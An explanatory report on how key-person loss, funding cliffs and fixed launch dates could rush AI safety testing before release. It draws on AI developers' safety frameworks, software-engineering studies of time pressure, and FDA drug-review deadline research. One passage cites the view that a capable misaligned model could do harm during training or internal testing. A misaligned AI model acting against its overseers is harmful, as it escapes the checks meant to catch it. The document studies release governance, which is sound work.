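# Key-person risk and internal deadlines as causes of premature AI deployment

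## What are key-person risk and internal deadlines, and how could they cause a premature AI release?

Key-person risk is the harm a project would suffer if one person, or a very few people, became unavailable. An internal deadline is a date that comes from a project's own leaders, funders, contracts or calendar. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because a company must choose when to release a new model, and much of the safety testing happens in the last weeks before release. Even a project with no rival could hurry a release because its money was running out, or because the one person who kept asking for another test had resigned. Haste is more usually explained by competitive pressure, which is the push to release before a rival does or in answer to a rival's release.

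### The basic terms

A bakery whose owner keeps all the recipes in her head has key-person risk, because the shop can't make bread if she breaks a hip. The Open Risk Manual entry *Key Person Risk* extends the idea to people who stay but stop performing as expected. It classes key-person risk as a concentration risk, like that of a bank that has lent too much to one borrower. According to Fortune (2023), a company's board should plan for illness, accident, unexpected death, criminal charges and sudden resignation. Fortune also counts a founder who has too much control, but that risk comes from the founder's power rather than their absence. It is clearer to use "key-person risk" only for unavailability, and to treat a date that a dominant founder imposes as an internal deadline.

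An internal deadline is like an opening night that an amateur theatre company has printed on its tickets. The company performs that evening whether or not the second act is ready, and the pressure to do so doesn't come from other theatres.

A funding cliff is a known point at which a project's money ends unless it meets a milestone or finds new funds. A project's runway is how long it can keep going on the money it has. Suppose a family is building a house, and the bank will pay the next instalment only once the roof is on. If the family can pay the builders for six more weeks, it has six weeks of runway and a strong reason to put the roof on in that time, even if the timber is still wet.

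Premature deployment means putting a system into use before its developer has finished the safety work it had judged necessary or had promised to do. Deployment can be premature even if the system turns out to be safe.

### From a trained model to a public release

Companies differ in the details, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have published enough of their procedures to show the usual steps.

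Before there is anything to test, a developer with a safety framework (published rules on which risks it tests for and what must follow from the results) first sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that itself tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies, and conditions for halting a deployment in a slightly different nine.

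Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and working safeguards, and they start while training is still under way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says the company tests "snapshots" from several points in training, then makes its final judgement of risk from the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can learn little about how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Some evaluations run automatically, while others need panels of specialists who try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate how much it helped.

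OpenAI similarly distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which may include expert testing or laboratory studies. Deep dives are slower, so they seem more likely to be rushed or skipped when time is short. However, a missing deep dive does not prove haste. Anthropic may omit some high-effort studies for a model that does not push the frontier because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment.

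After testing, the developer has to fix the problems it found. At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report must set out how severe harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may ask for more evidence or find the protections insufficient. A fix can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer may have to repeat earlier tests. Nobody knows at the outset how many rounds this will take, so it is hard to schedule before a fixed date.

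Outside testers are specialists who did not build the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some recent models got about a week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that during a longer testing period, the model may change so much that the public receives something different from what the outsiders tested.

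Outside testers also have little leverage. Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their good side, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. That makes it hard for testers to insist on another two weeks of testing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a newer arrangement in which four outside organisations assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises.

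The developer describes the tests and the model's known limits in a system card, which Anthropic publishes with each release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, would have developers state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. This disclosure is useful because a company can run every planned test and still leave nobody time to think about the results.

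The last step is sign-off. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who have examined the evidence most closely therefore do not make the final decision. A release gate is a point that a system cannot pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves. Whether sign-off is a real release gate depends on what happens when those conditions conflict with the launch date.

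Companies often deploy a model internally before launching it publicly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, since a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a company can deploy a model prematurely to its own staff well before any launch date.

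### Where the four pressures act

Pressure inside a project can come from its leader, money, schedule or staff. The table gives plausible hypotheses about how each could affect a release.

| Source | Steps most exposed | How it could hasten a release | How it could delay one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Choice of date; sign-off | A successor approves a launch to show that the company is in good hands | Nobody has authority to sign while the founder is in hospital |
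| Money | Expert studies; repeated rounds of fixes | The company launches to earn revenue or meet an investor's milestone | The company cannot pay for the computing that training or testing needs |
| Calendar | Whatever comes last, often outside testing and the write-up | Training overruns, but the announced date stays | The company misses its date and waits for the next suitable one |
| Staff | Evaluations; reading the results; fixes | Those who would have run a test, or objected, have gone | Their replacements need months to learn how the tests work |

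The calendar row is the easiest to believe, because if the end date is fixed and the early steps run late, the later steps get less time. The staff row needs more of an argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists separating the duties of assessment and development teams among its considerations for safety testing. That should make the testers more objective, but it could also mean that only a few people understand a particular test, so one or two resignations would matter a great deal.

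Losing a key person can delay a release as easily as hasten it. Suppose the head of biological testing resigns two months before a launch. The company might drop the tests that only she could interpret and release on time, or even early. Or it might decide that it cannot release without those tests and delay the launch until it finds a replacement. The effect of a founder's departure likewise depends on whether the founder had been pushing for the launch or holding it back. So a release that follows a resignation is, by itself, very weak evidence that the resignation hastened it. Better evidence would compare the launch date and test plan from before the person left with what the company then did, preferably across many projects.

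AI companies do sometimes delay releases over safety concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to the company's head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers, an occasion that might tempt a company to launch a product. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

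### Telling internal pressure from competition

One way to distinguish an internal deadline from competitive pressure is to ask whether the date would have stood if no rival existed. A university team whose grant ends on 30 June faces an internal deadline, because the grant would end then even if no other team were working on AI. If a company brings its launch forward by ten days because a competitor has just announced one, the pressure is competitive, since the company would otherwise have kept the later date.

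Many cases probably mix internal and competitive causes, and money is an obvious reason. Suppose a start-up has enough money for nine months, and investors will join its next funding round only if its model keeps up with a rival's. The deadline is internal, because the money would run out on the same day without the rival, but the need to match the rival's model by then comes from competition. If the start-up skips a test to do so in time, both causes contributed. The other internal causes can mix with competition in the same way. A founder may pick a release date out of optimism and refuse to move it because of a competitor, or a safety team may leave to join a competitor.

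The thought experiment is useful only if it removes the rival and leaves the project's existing contracts, bank balance and staff unchanged. In a world with no rivals at all, there might be no investors and no company, so every pressure would count as competitive. The test also requires evidence of when the deadline was first written down, who chose it, and whether it moved when the rival's plans did.

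A "yes" also does not prove that the cause was internal, because pressure can come from someone other than the company or a rival. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with approval customer by customer.

Competition can affect a developer's safety standards as well as its release dates. Under a clause in OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause does not list a shortage of money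 or a missed launch date as grounds for an adjustment, so if those pressures lower the standard, they do so informally, which is harder for outsiders to see.

### "Too early" compared with what?

Harm after a release is not reliable evidence that the release was premature, because the outcome also depends on luck. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five has a serious fault, that full testing finds and removes 90% of these faults, and that hurried testing removes only 45%. Of 100 fully tested models, 2 would be released with a serious fault, compared with 11 of 100 hurried ones. Even if every such fault led to harm, 89 of the hurried releases would still look fine, and 2 of the 13 harmful releases would come from developers who had skipped no tests. Real testing also misses things. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later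 get out of it.

The standard for calling a release premature therefore has to be set before the outcome is known. The natural standard is the developer's own plan, including the evaluations it said it would run, the results that would call for stronger safeguards, and the time it promised to outside testers. A release is premature if the developer went ahead before finishing that work, whether or not it harmed anyone.

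The drawback of this standard is that it favours companies with vague commitments. A company that promises little can hardly break its promises, and three of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had no capability thresholds. A release by such a company could count as "not premature" whether or not the model was safe.

Developers can also change their rules. All twelve of those policies provide for updates, which make sense as knowledge of the risks improves. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its safety policy. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A release should be judged against the version in force when the developer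 began testing the model. If the company loosens a rule between testing and launch, it should also explain why.

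## Why does a fixed date shorten safety testing?

When a project with a fixed launch date falls behind, testing is usually cut short because it comes near the end. Suppose a company plans to spend 20 weeks building a system and five weeks testing it. If building takes 15% longer than planned, only two weeks remain for testing, even if nobody decided that testing mattered less than building.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, explains the pressure on software testers in the same way. Postponing internal deadlines doesn't relieve that pressure if the final date stays fixed. Although less time remains to test a late system, it may need more testing than one that is on schedule, because developers who rushed to catch up have probably left more faults in it.

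### Visible dates and invisible gains

The company could move the date to allow another week of testing, but everyone would notice the delay and no one would see an accident that the testing prevented. If the extra week turned up no problems, the testers would seem to have held up the launch for no reason.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a sequence found repeatedly in more than a dozen case studies, in industries from cars to semiconductors. Workers under pressure skip maintenance, training or documentation, and output rises at once. The damage comes months later, when few people connect it with the shortcut.

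This can lead managers to overestimate the benefit of pressure. In one of Repenning and Sterman's worked examples, pressure from above yields six more productive hours per worker each week. Two come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing, and four from skipped improvement work. The manager can't see the skipped work, so she attributes all six hours to extra effort, three times the true figure, and will push harder next time.

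Engineers in these case studies also hid problems. At one firm they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects, hoping somebody else's would come to light first and give them time to catch up. Case studies can't show how common this habit is, but they do show how a launch date can look safe to the person approving it while several people in the room know about unresolved defects.

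### A model of testing time

A small model with illustrative numbers gives an idea of how much these incentives could matter. A system has one serious defect with probability p = 0.1. If the company releases the system with the defect, the harm is H = 1,000 in arbitrary units. Testing for t weeks finds the defect, if it exists, with probability 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ = 2 weeks, so each week of testing has about a 39% chance of finding a defect that the earlier weeks missed. Each week of delay causes a loss of c = 5 in the same units.

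The company releases the defect only if it exists and testing misses it, which has probability p·e^(−t/τ). The total expected cost is therefore:

c·t + p·H·e^(−t/τ)

The first term is the loss from waiting, which grows steadily. The second is the expected harm, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of releasing the defect | Expected harm avoided by the latest week |
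|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | – |
| 1 | 6.1% | 39.3 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 3.2 |

The fifth week of testing is the last one worth its cost of 5, and only barely. If the company can stop at any moment, it should stop when a little more testing would save as much as it costs, which is when (pH/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = c. Solving for t gives τ·ln(pH/(cτ)), or 2·ln(10), which is about 4.6 weeks. The chance of releasing the defect is then 1%.

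Now suppose building has overrun so badly that all the testing falls after the launch date, and the decision-maker loses 20 in bonus and embarrassment for each week past that date. Her best testing time is 2·ln(100/40), or about 1.8 weeks, and the chance of releasing the defect rises to 4%. A company short of money would also weigh each week of delay more heavily.

The decider also tests for 1.8 weeks if delay still costs 5 a week but she bears only a quarter of the harm, while users and the public bear the rest. She then weighs an expected harm of 25 instead of 100, and 2·ln(25/10) is again 1.8. If delay costs 20 a week and she also bears only a quarter of the harm, she does no testing at all, because testing would save her at most 12.5 a week.

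These choices make sense for her but are bad for the group as a whole. If the true cost of delay is 5 a week, the total expected cost is about 33 with 4.6 weeks of testing and 49 with 1.8 weeks.

The embarrassment of missing a launch date may come all at once rather than grow each week. Suppose the date leaves room for 1.8 weeks of testing. Extending testing to 4.6 weeks would prevent 30 units of expected harm and add 14 units of losses from delay, a net gain of 16. Even a decision-maker who bears all the harm would launch on the date if the embarrassment of missing it exceeded 16 units. Once she has missed the date, she can no longer avoid the embarrassment, so a company that has already announced a delay might as well finish its tests.

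### Where the model fails

Nobody knows p or H for a new AI system, so someone who wants to launch can easily guess low. If the decider thinks the chance of a defect is 2% when it is really 10%, she will stop testing after 1.4 weeks and leave a 5% chance of releasing the defect. The model also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, which is reasonable for a billing error but much less reasonable for an irreversible disaster.

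The smooth curve is another simplification. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment with students that gives some support for its general shape. Testers with a time limit found fewer defects overall but more per hour. But an expert study that needs three weeks may yield almost nothing after two. The model also leaves out the rounds of repair and retesting, since the company in it fixes the defect instantly and for free.

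More time also doesn't help if the tests can't detect the defects. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, testers tend to run more tests that confirm a program works than tests that could make it fail. Suppose the planned tests can't detect a third of the possible defects, however long they run. The best testing time then falls to 3.8 weeks, because the tests can find fewer defects, but the chance of releasing a defect rises to 4.3%. This company's problem is worse than the hurried company's, and a later launch date wouldn't solve it.

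Better or faster tests would help more. If τ fell from two weeks to one, the best testing time would be three weeks and the remaining risk 0.5%, so the company could launch sooner and more safely. One way to speed up testing is to divide the work among more people. In the student experiment, several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although somebody then had to remove the duplicates.

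AI tools might speed up testing as well, but extra tests of what a team already checks would do little to reveal problems it has overlooked. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a study of programming with and without AI, cites a survey in which 61% of respondents used AI to generate tests and only 32% used it to find untested parts of their code.

### Why the work runs late

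People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even if they know that similar work took longer in the past. This tendency is called the planning fallacy. For example, a student who has finished every essay at three in the morning still expects to finish the next one by dinner. Because of this tendency, projects finish building late more often than early, so when the release date is fixed, testers lose time more often than they gain it.

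The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that people underestimate how long a task will take because they picture its steps and pay too little attention to how such tasks usually turn out. Outsiders don't share this bias and tend to overestimate the time needed.

Kuutila and colleagues cite an estimate that 60–80% of software projects are late. In US defence programmes, Tate, an operations researcher, found that schedule slips were mainly associated with overly optimistic estimates. Neither finding proves that the planning fallacy is to blame, because people also have reasons to give low estimates that they don't believe. In one company that Kuutila and colleagues discuss, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear.

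The remedy depends on whether a wrong estimate is an honest mistake. A project can guard against honest mistakes with reference class forecasting, which means finding out how long similar projects took and starting from that figure. An AI company could look up how many weeks its last five models needed between the first test results and the final fix. This works less well for a new kind of test, because there is no record to consult. It won't help at all if the person making the estimate already knows the true figure and is afraid to say it.

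### Shortcuts that managers can't see

So far, one person has made the decision, knowing how much testing the system has had. In practice, she depends on what her staff tell her. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models what developers do when they can't finish a task properly by its deadline. They can report the delay or take a shortcut, deliberately leaving a flaw in the software to save time.

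INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a case in Austin in which a team had fallen behind installing software in a new factory. The team met its deadline by taking a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but only after its own part had become less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

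Austin's model has two developers, say Ann and Ben, who work for the same manager. Each has a probability q of getting an impossible deadline. If Ann reports that she is late while Ben appears to be on time, her career suffers by an amount C. If she takes a shortcut, the manager doesn't notice, but the poor quality hurts the company's reputation, which harms her by a smaller amount Q.

If Ben is honest about his delays, he will appear to be on time with probability 1 − q. Ann then loses (1 − q)·C on average by being honest and Q by taking a shortcut, so honesty is better for her when q is greater than 1 − Q/C. If C is 4 and Q is 2, the threshold is one half. Austin's surprising conclusion is that tighter deadlines can improve quality, because admitting a delay is no disgrace when most people are late.

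But Ann's honesty depends on Ben's. If he hides his delays, she is better off hiding hers too, no matter how common impossible deadlines are. An office that is used to shortcuts could therefore keep taking them after its manager tightens every deadline.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments on the model, which used students at a German university and the values of C and Q above. In one experiment, 48 students simply chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. In the other, 124 students did small web-programming tasks. The last column of the table is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of all assignments, possible and impossible.

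| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts per 100 impossible deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75 | 30 |
| | 60% | 42 | 25 |
| | 75% | 44 | 33 |
| | 90% | 21 | 19 |
| Programming | 40% | 58 | 26 |
| | 50% | 45 | 24 |
| | 70% | 37 | 27 |
| | 90% | 40 | 36 |

Basten and colleagues see support for Austin in the third column, since students who faced an impossible deadline were more honest about it when such deadlines were common. However, the last column is the one that matters to the software's users. In the programming experiment, students took more shortcuts overall when 90% of deadlines were impossible than when 40% were, because they had many more occasions to take one. Basten and colleagues doubt that a company could work with so many impossible deadlines.

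Austin's account of stigma seems more useful than his advice to tighten deadlines. If an AI company nearly always launches on the day it announced, a safety team that asks for two more weeks will stand out, so its members may prefer to call an unfinished test good enough. Austin also recommends setting both an honest estimate for planning and a tighter goal that people can miss without shame. A publicly announced launch date can hardly serve as the tighter goal.

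### What happens to software quality

In Kuutila and colleagues' review, nine of the studies that measured outcomes found lower quality under time pressure, and three found the opposite. Chance could easily explain two of those three results and at least one of the nine. Most studies also found that people worked more efficiently under pressure, at least up to a point. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work, which is also the assumption in the testing-time model.

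At one telecommunications company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of defects, and of 70% of those in which an algorithm was wrong or inefficient. Researchers studying failed software projects concluded that in six out of eight, an over-ambitious delivery date had led the team to skip quality checks. But they examined the projects after the failures, and people may blame the schedule because that is more comfortable than blaming themselves.

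The best-known study of company records, Nan and Harter's *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (2009), analysed 66 projects at a large technology firm. Nan and Harter expected moderate pressure to speed up the work and heavy pressure to slow it down. They found this pattern for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure. According to Kuutila and colleagues, projects with more schedule pressure took less time and effort throughout the range.

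Nan and Harter's findings don't show that schedule pressure is harmless, because they held quality constant in their analysis. They studied how quickly a team can produce software of a given quality, but a safety team needs to know how cutting the time affects quality. On that question, they report only simple correlations, which don't account for project size or complexity.

In *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) used one firm's records from 1984 to 1994 and found that projects finished fastest when managers had cut the team's own estimate by 55%. They found no significant effect on quality, but their sample was small, so they could easily have missed one. They also measured quality as the number of lines of code per defect found in testing. A team that tests less will usually find fewer defects, which makes its software look better by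 this measure. A study of hurried testing needs to count the defects that users find after release.

In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) examined 371 releases of eight open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) rather than relying on testers. They used a program to estimate, for each day, how long the code would take to clean up. That time clearly grew faster as a release date approached in half of the projects but not in the others, and they found no evidence that the dates caused the growth. For a home-automation project, new problem reports jumped just after 85% of the release dates. The developers might have rushed, but it could equally be that many people had just installed the new version.

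Most of these projects release several times a year, and some every month or week, so a developer who misses a fixed date can wait for the next release with little harm. A company that launches one major model on one advertised day doesn't have that option, so its developers are probably under more pressure than the open-source figures suggest.

The software research makes it likely that time pressure lowers quality, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect that could be applied to AI safety tests. Almost all of it concerns ordinary defects, which users report and developers can repair. Drug regulators' review deadlines are a closer comparison for rare, serious harms.

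### The case for deadlines

Having no deadline also causes problems, because work tends to expand to fill the time available (Parkinson's law). Developers with time to spare may slow down or add features that nobody asked for, and safety testers may repeat a test they already understand well. In the model, the sixth week of testing is a net loss, so a deadline that stopped the team after the fifth would be an improvement. Delay also does harm if people are waiting for something useful, such as a fix for a security flaw.

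Deadlines can also help people face bad news. Kuutila and colleagues describe one experiment in which people under time pressure were less willing to continue a failing project, and another in which they were more willing to report problems. These results conflict with the liars' club, probably because the engineers at the companies Repenning and Sterman studied feared retribution from their managers, while people in an experiment have little to lose by speaking up.

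The evidence is strongest for intermediate deadlines. Kuutila and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which such deadlines improved both the quality of people's work and their use of time. They also make sense for projects, because a single date a year away lets everyone put off the difficult parts, which leaves testers less time at the end. If the builders have to hand over a working version every month, the testers can start early and the company learns that it is behind in time to do something about it.

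Some unassigned time between deadlines also seems to help. At one large software company, teams worked for several weeks, then stopped writing code for a while to review their work and deal with surprises. They kept to their schedules better than before. Basten and colleagues point out that builders who know about such a reserve may use it up. A reserve for safety testing therefore needs protection from earlier overruns.

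A deadline is most likely to do good when people can meet it by wasting less time, and when someone would notice if they cut tests to meet it. It also helps if the consequences of missing it are small compared with the harm the deadline might cause. A date for finishing the builders' work can easily meet all these conditions, particularly if the company counts the testing weeks from the day the builders actually finish. A public launch date often won't meet them, because outsiders can immediately see whether the company met the date but not which tests it skipped.

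## Do drug approvals made just before a deadline cause more harm?

Drug review is a useful comparison for AI because regulators decide by a deadline whether a drug is safe enough, then record harms for years afterwards. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 560 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2019. The agency later took safety action on 130 of them. No other regulator competes with the FDA to approve drugs for American patients, so if its decisions get worse as a deadline approaches, competition is unlikely to be the reason.

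By the time a company applies for approval, it has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug on people. Its application can run to 100,000 pages. The reviewers decide whether to approve the drug and, if so, at what dose, for which patients and with what warnings. A hurried reviewer might let through a dangerous drug, or approve a good one without a warning about a harmful combination.

### The American review deadlines

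In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. It had 12 months (later cut to 10) to review a standard drug and six months to review a priority drug, which treats a serious condition or improves on existing treatments. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. Congress imposed these deadlines, so they aren't strictly internal, but they don't come from a rival either.

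*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once the deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. The FDA's approvals from before the deadlines show no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

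The evidence that the rush made drugs less safe is disputed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market for safety reasons or a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. He also said the FDA had missed many warnings itself.

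Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied for the FDA in 2008. The data behind their letter also cover 88 deadline drugs and 226 others. Of the deadline drugs, 5.7% left the market for safety reasons, compared with 2.7% of the others, and 11.4% got a new boxed warning, compared with 8.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If deadlines had no effect, a gap in withdrawals this large would occur by chance about one time in five. But there were only 11 withdrawals, so the data are also compatible with deadlines doubling the risk.

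If each drug on the FDA's list counts once, 13 of the deadline drugs (15%) and 23 of the others (10%) had a severe problem. So Carpenter and the FDA found almost the same rate for the deadline drugs and disagreed mostly about the rate for the others.

The list also shows that a slow review does not guarantee safety. Duract, a painkiller, went through three rounds of review over almost 28 months and stayed on the market for less than a year. The FDA approved Vioxx, another painkiller, just under six months after receiving the application, and it left the market five years later.

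### Larger studies, same dispute

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with 337 drugs, comparing those the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.5 to 32. The results generally held when they matched each deadline drug with similar drugs.

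The researchers suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. The agency consulted advisory committees less often once the deadlines applied. The evidence that it consulted them least for drugs approved just before a deadline is weaker, because that result was significant in only one of two analyses.

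The FDA's economists objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*, where Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in the 2012 data and said that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found no robust or significant link between review deadlines and later safety problems.

One such explanation is that drugs still awaiting a decision near the deadline differ from those that the FDA approved early. Reviewers can approve an easy drug in month four but may need until the last week for a worrying one. Consistent with this, Doernberg and colleagues found that among 260 more recent drugs, those whose review took over 400 days had their first safety action much sooner after approval. Reviewers probably spent longer on drugs that already worried them, since a longer review surely wouldn't make a drug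 more dangerous. However, this bias doesn't necessarily exaggerate the harm from deadlines, because the comparison group also includes difficult drugs that the FDA sent back to the company and approved long after the deadline.

Two studies from 2017 also disagree. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, analysed 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or boxed warnings. Priority drugs, which have a shorter review deadline, were 3.5 times as likely to get a new boxed warning. The researchers' explanation, reported in *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017), is that doctors accept riskier drugs for more serious illnesses, which is simpler than attributing the difference to the deadline. All five researchers had a connection to the agency whose work they were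 judging, although that doesn't make their analysis wrong.

*Postmarketing adverse effects of drugs* (Modest, 2017) summarises a study by Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs from 2001 to 2010. The 52 drugs that the FDA had approved within 60 days of the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. The two studies' samples overlap heavily in time. Their results probably differ partly because Downing's team counted 123 safety events, many less serious than a withdrawal or boxed warning, which made a difference easier to detect. The team also included biological drugs, such as antibodies, which had more safety events than ordinary drugs.

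Deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. It seems more likely than not that they also made some approvals less safe, but the size of that effect is very uncertain, and the studies can't fully separate the effects of haste from the effects of some drugs being harder to review.

### The December surge

Calendar dates offer a better test than legal deadlines. A legal deadline falls at the same point in every drug's review, but the end of December falls four months into some reviews and nine months into others. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, used this difference to study 3,312 US approvals and 4,871 in the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980.

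In the main sample, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. The December share was 15.1% in the United States and 21.1% elsewhere. US approvals were also 45.5% more common in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of its earlier ten-day periods. They also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not. In Asia, approvals rose before Lunar New Year, though the statistical evidence for that rise is weaker. Cohen and colleagues count Japan among the countries that celebrate the holiday, but Japan moved its New Year to 1 January in 1873.

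Cohen and colleagues found no rule that requires regulators to approve more drugs just before a holiday or the end of a month or year. Regulators have a target time for each application, and these targets differ between countries. The FDA reports its yearly output for a financial year that ends in September, so if it were trying to fill a quota, approvals should surge in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a new year, month or holiday, which makes these dates internal deadlines.

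Their appendix has a small model of why a clear desk could cost lives. A regulator gains R by approving a drug and loses C if the drug turns out to be unsafe. It can also pay a cost of delay, d, to find out for certain. If p is the probability that the drug is safe, the regulator does best to approve it immediately when:

p > 1 − d/(C − R)

Suppose R is 10, C is 50 and d is normally 2. The regulator then approves a drug immediately only if it is at least 95% sure that the drug is safe. If the approaching holiday raises d to 6, 85% is enough. If a drug has a 90% chance of being safe, the regulator would ask for more study in October but approve it in December. One in ten such drugs would be unsafe.

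In this model, haste also produces more rejections, because the regulator rejects any drug with p below d/R, and that threshold rises from 20% to 60% in the example. Cohen and colleagues couldn't check this prediction because they had no dates for rejections. They give several reasons to expect hurried regulators to favour approval. The FDA mentions its approvals when it asks Congress for money, companies and patients protest against rejections, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

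### More reports of harm

Cohen and colleagues measured harm by counting adverse event reports, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe a suspected bad reaction to a drug. They compared drugs for the same disease from the same year. The table shows their main estimates, converted to percentages.

| Time of approval | Reports in the US | Reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
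| Last ten days of a month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

The US figure for December narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and its plausible range runs from roughly zero to 50%. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. In an alternative analysis, reports for December drugs roughly double in the US but don't rise significantly in the EU. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges suggest, because a drug that treats three diseases appears three times in the data and the calculation treats those entries as separate drugs.

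A popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it. For the US, Cohen and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of prescriptions, as well as the disease, year and priority status. The December gap then grew to about 41%. With similar controls, drugs approved in December had about 24% more reports of deaths.

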